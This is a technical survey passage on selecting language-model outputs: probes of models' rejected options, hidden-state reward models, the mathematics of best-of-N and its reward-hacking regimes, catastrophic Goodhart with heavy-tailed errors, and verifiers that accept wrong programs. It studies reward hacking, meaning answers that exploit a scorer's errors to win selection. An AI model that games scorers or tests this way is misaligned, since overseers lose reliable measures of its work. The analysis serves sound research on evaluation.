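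Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, applied this to Llama-3.2 3B. In one question, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the percentage profit or loss if the book sells for 25.75 instead. The model worked out that the book cost 25.00, which makes the correct answer a 3% profit, but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the distribution over final answers shifted sharply from the correct answer to "3% loss", which the model then gave. Steering the model towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that word and almost never after it.

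This is a real instance of the problem in the earlier multiplication example, and a program that compared finished solutions could have caught the mistake. However, Zur and colleagues used only four examples in the steering analysis, and they chose ones where the model was uncertain. Small models could answer many of the questions in the probe experiments without reasoning, so the results don't conflict.

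Zur and colleagues also found that Llama's activations reflected the range of possible outcomes. A probe on those activations predicted the distribution of final answers with an error (KL divergence) of 0.11. The error was 0.19 for a probe on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, which had read the same text, and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information about its own tendencies that the text alone does not, although the test used only ten questions and Llama is the larger model. This is good evidence that a model can represent several outcomes at once, but not that it judges which one is best.

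Tasks that require a search may fall in between. In *ChainSearch* (2026), probes early in the reasoning predicted well above chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their predictions generally improved as the reasoning went on.

### Looking for the rejected option

Comparing options involves representing at least one that is rejected, so several researchers have looked inside models for information about options they didn't choose. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed hidden states (the activations at each layer and token) into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes shared. On path-finding tasks, the states before the answer retained information about correct routes that the model did not go on to write. The amount depended on the task's difficulty and the model's quality. However, a network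 can store two routes without ranking them, so this finding doesn't establish that the model compared them.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how hard such findings are to interpret. Gemma-4-31B had to choose between two branches of a small graph, and Sion used a probe to identify a state on the branch the model rejected. In one version, the probe got both members of a matched pair right 69% of the time. But there were only two candidate states, so a control that identified the state on the chosen branch and picked the other one scored 82%. The probe's success was therefore not specific evidence about the rejected branch.

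Sion then built pairs of graphs in which the model's choice stayed the same and only the continuation of the rejected branch changed. The probe identified that continuation 52.1% of the time (chance is 50%), and identified the chosen branch's continuation 75.6% of the time. When the changed lines came earlier in the prompt, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70.3%. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks a representation of the rejected route. This caution is justified, because an earlier probe in the same project had failed to read even labels printed in the prompt.

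Networks can select between pieces of information. As part of a study of how models retrieve facts, *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model two records, such as "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep", and asked for the first or second marker. The difference between the two requests was used to find a direction in the activations associated with selecting a record. But the prompt specified which record to return, so the model had no options to weigh.

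The closest thing to internal weighing appears in models that reason by passing hidden states back through the network instead of writing words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that first spreads probability over all the options. It then shifts probability towards one, typically a wrong answer that superficially resembles the question, and either strengthens that choice or switches to another. It settles faster on easy questions. This looks a lot like deliberation, but it takes repeated passes through the network, whereas an ordinary model produces each token in a single pass.

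Similar claims about Coconut, another model of this kind, have not held up well. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found that Coconut did about as well without its hidden reasoning steps, because it had learned to extract answers directly from the question. However, a version trained from scratch showed signs of representing several next steps at once. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that probability in an apparent parallel search was concentrated on nodes leading to the correct answer, whereas a real parallel search would also spread probability over wrong candidates.

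### Turning the generator's activations into a scorer

Hidden-state reward models use the generator's activations to compare its answers from outside, without testing whether the generator compares them itself. For *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) sampled 64 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by whether the final answer was right, and saved the generator's activations at the end of each reasoning step. They then trained a network with about 2 million parameters on these activations to score correct solutions above wrong ones. At test time, the network picks the highest-scoring of eight solutions.

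With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, versions of this scorer selected a correct answer to 86–87% of GSM8K problems, compared with 82% for a scorer of similar size that read only the text. Given one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, they ranked the correct one higher 69–72% of the time, while the text scorer did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

So the generator carries information about correctness that ordinary sampling doesn't use, which is notable given how little the generator's own probabilities helped Wang and colleagues. The comparison with the text scorer is somewhat unfair, though, because the text scorer had to learn to process language from scratch, while the activations came from a model that already could. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters, given only the text, did about as well on GSM8K and better on harder problems. A capable enough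 scorer can therefore find much of the evidence of a mistake in the written solution too.

When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before answering, activations from the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH problems, compared with 0.67 for activations from the whole text. Li and Zhu suggest that the model may represent a wrong hypothesis while it reasons and then correct it. If so, activations early in the reasoning are a poor guide to the quality of the final answer.

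For ordinary models, outside selection mostly adds a step that nobody has shown to exist inside the forward pass. It draws on information that is already partly in the generator's activations, which can represent several outcomes and contain clues about whether a solution is right. But Li and Zhu still had to generate eight complete solutions, provide correctness labels as the standard for judging them, and write the rule that picks the highest-scoring one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, at least one of the eight candidates was correct on 87.1% of MATH problems, but the scorer selected a correct one on only 56.8%, which leaves plenty of room for a better scorer.

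## Mathematical results on choosing the highest-scoring answer

If Li and Zhu had drawn eighty candidates instead of eight, the pool would have been more likely to contain a correct solution, but it would also have contained more wrong solutions that the scorer might overrate. For best-of-N, a fairly short calculation shows which effect matters more, once we specify how the scorer errs and what counts as a good answer. Theorists disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about these two things.

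### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. We can therefore replace each score with its rank $u$ among all the answers the generator might write to the same prompt, so that an answer with $u = 0.9$ outscores 90% of them. If no two answers tie, the rank of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of $N$ draws ranks at or below $u$ only if every draw does, which happens with probability $u^N$. The derivative of this is the winner's density:

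$$p_N(u) = N u^{N-1}.$$

With one candidate the density is flat, and as $N$ grows it concentrates near 1. The winner comes from the top tenth of the generator's answers 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% of the time with 16. The winner's average rank is $N/(N+1)$. The density never exceeds $N$, so best-of-N can't make any answer more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the generator.

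The KL divergence sums up the whole shift in one number. It is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made them:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 p_N(u) \log p_N(u)\, du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log u \, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the winner. The result is 0.64 nats for $N = 4$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$. Because of the logarithm, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 adds only about four nats.

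Researchers commonly treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer prefers 1. Selection can at most make 1 certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

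| $N$ | KL from the formula | True KL for the two-answer generator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.69 |

The formula gives too high a value here because an answer with probability 0.5 takes up half of the rank scale. As $N$ grows, the winning rank keeps climbing within that half, which increases the formula's value even though every rank in that half gives the user the same answer.

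Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula overestimates by at most $2N(N-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. For an essay, that probability is practically zero, so the formula is accurate. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well off at about 20 candidates in their test on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The correction favours best-of-N, which differs less from its generator than earlier published curves suggested.

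Other selection rules can move the output further from the model's original distribution than best-of-n does. A resampling program that accepts only answers in the top sixteenth by score needs 16 draws on average. Its divergence is $\log 16$, or 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16, and its output outscores a fresh draw 96.9% of the time instead of 94.1%. When a program chooses block by block, as beam search does, the upper bound on divergence for the whole answer is the formula's value multiplied by the number of blocks. Ten rounds of picking the best of four continuations could therefore move the output by up to 6.4 nats, more than picking the best of 1,000 finished answers.

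The divergence formula doesn't involve the quality of the answers, so a scorer that ranks every answer correctly and one that ranks them in reverse order give the same divergence. A small divergence therefore doesn't show that the generator has kept its abilities, though many developers treat it as a sign that it has.

### A winner's curse that does no harm

To bring quality in, let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers whose score has rank $u$. The expected true quality of the selected answer is then

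$$Q(N) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

Whether more candidates help depends entirely on the shape of $q$.

Suppose answer quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Quality and error are interchangeable in the sum, so each accounts on average for half of the score. If the highest-scoring answer scores 3, its expected quality is 1.5.

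| $N$ | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | With a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Economists call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions. The score overstates the winner's quality more as candidates are added, by 0.73 with four and by 2.29 with a thousand. But the winner's quality also keeps rising. Even if the error had nine times the variance of quality, so that only a tenth of the apparent gain was real, more candidates would still help. The winner's curse alone is therefore not enough to cause reward hacking. Quality falls only if the answers the scorer rates highest are worse than those it rates just below them.

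### One exploit in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of the generator's answers are exploits, which are worthless but have some feature that earns the top score. The other 99% vary uniformly in quality from 0 to 1, and the scorer ranks them perfectly. If even one exploit is among the candidates, best-of-N returns it. The chance that there is none is $0.99^N$, and in that case the best of $N$ ordinary answers has an average quality of $N/(N+1)$. Expected quality is therefore

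$$Q(N) = 0.99^N \cdot \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

| $N$ | 1 | 4 | 9 or 10 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

By $N = 69$, selection does worse than returning a single random answer, although the average score has risen the whole way.

Given two random answers, this scorer would put them in the wrong order only when exactly one is an exploit, so it would rank 98% of pairs correctly. Researchers usually test reward models this way, on pairs of typical answers, but such tests barely measure accuracy at the very top of the ranking, which is the part best-of-N uses.

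Making exploits rarer helps less than one might hope. If a share $\varepsilon$ of answers are exploits, going from $N-1$ candidates to $N$ multiplies expected quality by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{N^2}{N^2-1},$$

which exceeds 1 only while $N$ is below $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the factor is exactly 1 at $N = 10$, which is why 9 and 10 candidates tie. If exploits were a hundred times rarer, the peak would move only tenfold, to about 100 candidates, with an expected quality of 0.98.

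### Errors with heavy tails

In the exploit example, the worst answers get the largest errors. Errors unrelated to quality can also ruin selection if very large ones are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out how common they need to be in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. In one part of the paper, they model selection as returning a random answer from those that score above a threshold $t$. Raising $t$ has much the same effect as raising $N$.

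Suppose that the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger, technical sense), and that quality has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as $t$ goes to infinity,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \geq t] \to \mathbb{E}[V].$$

In the limit, the selected answers are no better than random ones, though their scores grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target.

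Suppose quality is standard normal and the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x \geq 1$. The chance of an error above 10 is one in a thousand, while the chance of quality above 10 is about $8 \times 10^{-24}$. Nearly every answer that scores far above 10 has ordinary quality and a large error.

The opposite holds for light tails. If quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of it, with a tail that falls off faster than any exponential (as a normal distribution's does), the average quality of the selected answers grows without bound. The noisy but fair scorer is an example.

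Heavy tails also undermine the KL divergence penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes this penalty to keep the model close to the original, in the hope that this limits how much it can exploit the reward. But if the score is heavy-tailed, shifting a small probability, $c/t$, onto answers that score above $t$ raises the average score by at least about $c$, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. If true quality has a light tail, its gain also shrinks towards zero, so a model can reach an enormous average reward while staying close to the original and getting no better.

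Kwa and colleagues tested whether scores have heavy tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. On strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the evidence for Starling was ambiguous.

They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method from research on jailbreaks. The best ones scored only modestly higher than ordinary text and were extremely improbable. A model that produced the best of them 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13.35 nats, about as much as best-of-N with 1.7 million candidates, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't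 prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails would be reassuring if errors were independent of quality, but Kwa and colleagues think that they probably aren't. They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, so that the scorer is unbiased, and selection still fails. Quality is standard normal. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get a large random error, and all others get none. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling answer that got lucky, so its quality can't exceed 1 however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0. It is in fact 1, because answers near the top of the middling range need the least luck.)

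The authors suspect that this sort of dependence explains why quality fell in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), although they allow that those reward models may simply have had heavier tails. In the exploit example, dependence alone reduces quality to zero. The scores there are bounded, so heavy tails can't be the cause.

### How many times can quality turn?

These examples cover quality that rises forever, levels off and collapses. Khalaf and colleagues tried to establish what shapes are possible in general. Their Theorem 1 applies to any selection method with a single strength setting $\theta$, such as $N$ in best-of-N, and it assumes the following:

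1. Once scores are converted to ranks, the method gives the selected answer a density $p_\theta(u)$. For any two settings $\theta_2 > \theta_1$, the ratio $p_{\theta_2}(u)/p_{\theta_1}(u)$ increases with $u$, so stronger selection always favours higher ranks.
2. The rate of change $\partial \log p_\theta(u) / \partial \theta$ is continuous and strictly increasing in $u$.
3. True quality is bounded and never negative.

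Best-of-N meets the first two conditions because the ratio, $(N_2/N_1)\,u^{N_2-N_1}$, and the rate of change, $1/N + \log u$, both increase with $u$.

The theorem shows that as selection gets stronger, expected quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. This gives four regimes. In monotonic improvement, quality rises throughout. In reward hacking, it rises and then falls. In the regime termed reward grokking, it falls and then rises, and in immediate decline it falls throughout.

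The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result. The theorem allows at most one turning point and does not imply that quality must ever fall. For example, a scorer that ranks every answer correctly meets all the conditions and never leaves the first regime.

Even the claim about a single turning point is too strong as stated. Suppose that answers have quality 1 if their score rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or between 0.99 and 0.999, and quality 0 otherwise. This satisfies every assumption, but expected quality turns three times:

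| $N$ | 1 | 3 | 27 | 255 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

A real scorer could plausibly behave like this, overrating padded answers, ranking excellent ones above them, and putting a few exploits at the top.

The proof relies on a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which implies that averaging a fixed function over densities like these can't add sign changes. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to a product of true quality and the rate of change, but that product varies with $\theta$, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

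A narrower version holds for best-of-N. If $q(u)$ rises to a single peak and then falls, expected quality has at most one peak as $N$ grows. This is because $q(u) - c$ changes sign at most twice for any fixed level $c$, so expected quality can cross that level at most twice, first up and then down. The exploit example meets this condition because quality rises up to rank 0.99 and then drops to zero.

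The paper's test for telling the regimes apart can also be wrong. It checks whether quality rises or falls at the bottom and top of the ranking. In the paper's toy example, quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which is flat at the bottom and falling at the top, so the test predicts an immediate decline. But expected quality rises from 0.19 with one candidate to 0.68 with 12 or 13 before it falls. These errors matter in practice because anyone who tunes $N$ by looking for the point where quality stops rising may settle on a low peak and miss a higher one.

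### A bound on what best-of-N can lose

The calculations so far assume that we know $q(u)$. In practice developers may have only a rough idea of how accurate the scorer is overall. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what best-of-N can guarantee from that alone. They let the true reward $r^*$ and the scorer's estimate $\hat r$ range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, and they measure the scorer by its mean squared error on the generator's typical answers:

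$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator's distribution.

They compare best-of-N with some better distribution of answers, $\pi^*$, that we would like to match. The difference in expected true reward is the regret. How hard $\pi^*$ is to match depends on a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

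A large coefficient $C$ means poor coverage. For example, if the generator writes a good answer one time in 50, and $\pi^*$ gives only good answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator, then $C = 50$.

Once $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

$$R_{\max} \cdot \frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}.$$

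The first term accounts for drawing too few answers, in which case the pool may contain nothing as good as what $\pi^*$ would give. The term shrinks like $C/N$, so a generator that rarely writes good answers needs proportionally more draws.

The second term is the loss from relying on the scorer, and it follows from the density of the winner's rank. Selection makes an answer at rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $w = N u^{N-1}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on selected answers is at most $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the average of $w^2$. That average is $N^2/(2N-1)$, which is never more than $N$, so the error is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. A scorer that is accurate on typical answers can still be inaccurate on selected ones, because selection favors the highest ranks, where the scorer's errors may be large.

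For a sense of scale, take $R_{\max} = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignore the constants and the logarithm:

| $N$ | Search term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is an upper bound on the loss. A scorer whose errors are spread evenly, or happen to favour good answers, can do much better. When the sum is 1, the bound adds no information, because regret can't exceed 1 on this scale.

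Still, Huang and colleagues proved that the upper bound on best-of-N's loss can't be lowered much in general. For large $N$, there are cases in which best-of-N loses about $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. They constructed these cases by placing the scorer's errors on answers so rare that they appear only when $N$ is large.

The $N$ that minimizes the bound grows roughly as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a regret of roughly $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. No selection method can guarantee less than about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and a more elaborate method in the same paper achieves that rate. For a good scorer with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a coverage coefficient near 1, the regret is about 0.01 for tuned best-of-N and 0.001 for the best achievable method. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-N can't close this gap with any $N$.

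The coefficient $C$ is an average, so $\pi^*$ may favour a few answers far more strongly than $C$ suggests. There is an important exception when no answer is more than $C_\infty$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the generator. The search term then shrinks exponentially in $N$, and tuned best-of-N achieves a regret of about $\sqrt{C_\infty \varepsilon^2}$, up to a logarithm. The generator with one good answer in 50 is such a case, because its largest ratio is also 50.

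### Is best-of-N optimal after all?

In their 2026 reply, Sriraman and Block argue that the conclusion depends on measuring the wrong things. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They first object to the squared error because doubling every score changes it, even though best-of-N still picks the same answers. They replace it with a pairwise error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, roughly the share of pairs of typical answers that the scorer puts in the wrong order. In the exploit example, this error is 0.02.

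Their second objection is to expected reward, which they replace with the win-rate against a fresh draw from the generator. They later extend the results to other opponents that are close enough to the generator.

They also measure coverage differently, by how much of $\pi^*$ lies beyond $M$ times the generator's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - M\right)_+\right],$$

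where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. For the generator with one good answer in 50, this is 0.5 at $M = 25$ and zero from $M = 50$ on. Their bound on the win-rate that best-of-N loses relative to $\pi^*$ is, up to a constant,

$$N \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

It has the same structure as the earlier bound, with one term that grows with $N$ and one that shrinks. The difference is in the matching lower bound. For any selection method with the same access to the generator and scorer, there are cases in which it loses at least about $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M$, even at the best possible $M$. Tuned best-of-N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and nothing more elaborate can do substantially better on this measure. (The lower bound assumes a generator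 that gives no single answer a positive probability, a reasonable idealisation for long texts.)

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | expected true reward | win-rate |
| Scorer's error | mean squared error | share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Coverage | average probability ratio | excess over $M$ times the generator |
| Error term grows like | $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ | $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, with a logarithm |
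| Tuned best-of-N | suboptimal in general | optimal up to a logarithm |

An invented example shows why it matters whether the goal is reward or win-rate. A generator writes an outstanding answer, worth 1, once in a thousand draws, and its other answers are worth between 0 and 0.1. One selection method always finds the outstanding answer, while another always misses it and returns the best of the rest. The second method's reward is at least 0.9 lower, but its win-rate against a fresh draw is 99.9%, compared with 99.95% for the first. The cases that Huang and colleagues use against best-of-N also involve large differences in reward on a few improbable answers, which Sriraman and Block point out hardly affect the win-rate.

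The two results are therefore compatible, as Sriraman and Block say. A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward, and a scorer with zero pairwise error can have any squared error. They also note that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the theoretically superior method, or needed fewer samples, which is decent evidence that the worst cases are uncommon in practice. Huang and colleagues had already conceded that squared error may make their bounds too cautious.

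Win-rate seems the better measure for a chatbot whose developers have only comparisons to work with. It is a poor measure when some failures are much worse than others, because it counts a clumsy answer and a dangerous one equally, as one loss each. In medical advice, for example, the severity of a failure matters, and so does the gap that Huang and colleagues found.

Both sides accept that best-of-N is essentially optimal when answers are simply right or wrong and $N$ is well chosen, because expected reward and win-rate are then equivalent. They also agree that selection can't compensate for a generator that almost never writes good answers, and that too large an $N$ leads to reward hacking on either measure. Even with a perfect scorer, matching a $\pi^*$ that makes some answers $M$ times more likely than the generator does can take on the order of $M$ draws. In the exploit example, the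 win-rate peaks at 82% with 9 or 10 candidates and drops to 52% with 64, and quality follows almost exactly the same pattern.

Every favourable result for best-of-N thus assumes that someone has chosen $N$ well. The right choice depends on the scorer's error and the generator's coverage, which developers rarely know. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to tell at what $N$ quality starts to decline, especially for an individual prompt. For example, someone who believed that one in 10,000 answers was an exploit, when the true rate was one in 100, would draw about 100 candidates and expect a quality of 0.98 but get 0.36.

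## Accuracy limits of pass-or-fail verifiers and votes

When answers are simply right or wrong, the best $N$ depends on how often at least one candidate is correct and how often the selection step then picks a correct one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, called these coverage and precision and measured how they change with the number of candidates. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model now well out of date, to draw 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. As the number of samples per problem grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 79.8% to 95.3%, but the accuracy of common selection methods, such as majority voting and reward models, rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%.

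Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the released samples in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and found 98% coverage, meaning that at least one sample was right on about 125 of the 128 problems. Majority voting levelled off at about 43%. A large vote returns the generator's most common final answer, so that answer is right on about 55 of the problems.

Poor selection explains only part of this gap. Coverage on MATH counts only the final answer, and a model with 10,000 attempts has many chances to guess it. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt, reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Many of those solutions are probably lucky guesses, which a good scorer should reject.

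Brown and colleagues were more optimistic about programming, where tests can check every candidate. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek model resolved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. But they counted an issue as resolved if any candidate passed the repository's tests, which assumes the tests never pass a wrong program.

### How false accepts limit accuracy

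Suppose that the generator solves a problem with probability $p$, and that the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A single attempt then produces a correct, accepted answer with probability $a = \tau p$, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability

$$s = a + f(1-p).$$

A resampling program returns the first accepted candidate and gives up after $N$ attempts. It returns a correct answer on attempt $k$ if the verifier rejects the first $k-1$ candidates and then accepts a correct one, which happens with probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding up the attempts gives Iyengar's success formula:

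$$S_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-s)^{k-1} a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and $a/s$ is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. More attempts push the factor in brackets towards 1 but don't change $a/s$, so the chance of success can't exceed $a/s$, the precision ceiling. The same formula holds for a program that draws all $N$ candidates and picks one of the accepted ones at random, because that is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first accepted one.

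With $p = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, we get $a = 0.18$ and $s = 0.26$, so the ceiling is 69%. The table compares this verifier with two that accept fewer wrong answers.

| $N$ | Coverage | Success, $f = 0.1$ | Success, $f = 0.01$ | Success, $f = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 96% | 100% |

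If $f = 0$, as for a sound proof checker, the ceiling disappears. The verifier still rejects a tenth of the correct answers, but the program only needs a few more attempts as a result.

Bayes' rule gives a quick way to calculate the ceiling. Before checking, the odds that an answer is correct are $p/(1-p)$, and acceptance multiplies them by $\tau/f$. In the example, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, which puts the ceiling at 69%. Raising $\tau$ from 0.9 to 1 would lift it only to 71%, whereas halving $f$ would lift it to 82%.

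The accuracy limit is much lower for hard problems. If the generator is right one time in 50 and the verifier stays the same, an accepted answer is correct only 16% of the time. Coverage would exceed 99% with 256 attempts, but the program would nearly always have stopped long before then, usually at a wrong answer.

The effect of false accepts is easy to miss when a verifier checks only a few candidates. Iyengar shows that they reduce the success rate by at most $Nf$ compared with a verifier that never makes any. With a false-accept rate of $f = 0.01$ and $N = 4$ attempts, this bound is four percentage points and the actual loss is less than one, so a developer who tests a verifier on a handful of candidates may conclude that it is nearly perfect.

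With a single attempt, the formula reduces to $S_1 = \tau p$, so a filter cannot increase the number of problems solved. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, using a language model to estimate the probability that each patch was correct. Submitting a single patch without checking it resolved 32.5% of issues. Submitting it only if the estimated probability was at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, which implies the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. The best policy used no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

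The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average success rate can be misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B gained 1.6 percentage points, while treating their failures as independent predicted a gain of 5. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 different submitted systems all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues.

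### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for this accuracy limit on real programming benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as the standard of correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then measured how many of those that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

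One task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so it would turn 2.7 into 2, but it passed because the original tests used only integers. Other programs failed on empty lists, dropped repeated items or ran too slowly on large inputs. More than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks in the analysis.

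Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, which limits how much resampling can help those models. If the share of a weak model's accepted programs that are correct is below a stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt, the weak model cannot match that accuracy with any number of attempts. Several of the models tested could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. In the invented example above, resampling could not match a model that solves more than 69% of problems on its first attempt.

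The result probably understates the problem, because the extended tests can also miss bugs. But the original tests were unusually thin, and a team with a thorough test suite would have a higher accuracy limit. Stroebl and colleagues also left open what happens when a language model writes the tests, which adds the risk of rejecting correct programs.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

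Under the success formula, extra attempts never reduce the chance of returning a correct answer, but they increase the chance of returning a wrong one. This matters if a bug in deployed software is worse than an unfinished task.

Stroebl and colleagues gave a program 1 point for returning a correct solution and 0 for returning nothing, and deducted between 0 and 8 points for returning a wrong one. They drew 200 solutions per HumanEval task and replayed them in 1,000 random orders to find the best number of attempts, assuming that computing is free. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. With a large enough penalty, the best choice is not to attempt the task.

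It may seem odd that later attempts are worse, since the generator doesn't remember its earlier ones. The reason is that easy tasks drop out first. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of the time, and hard tasks 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The following figures come from these values:

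| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Attempt gives a correct accepted program | Attempt gives a wrong accepted program | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 42% |

After two rejections, the task is almost certainly hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, sampling should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, sampling should stop after one attempt, and if it is more than about five times the benefit, sampling shouldn't start.

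These numbers depend heavily on the generator. For the Code Llama models, the rate of false accepts rose more gradually as attempts increased, so the best number of attempts was often much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

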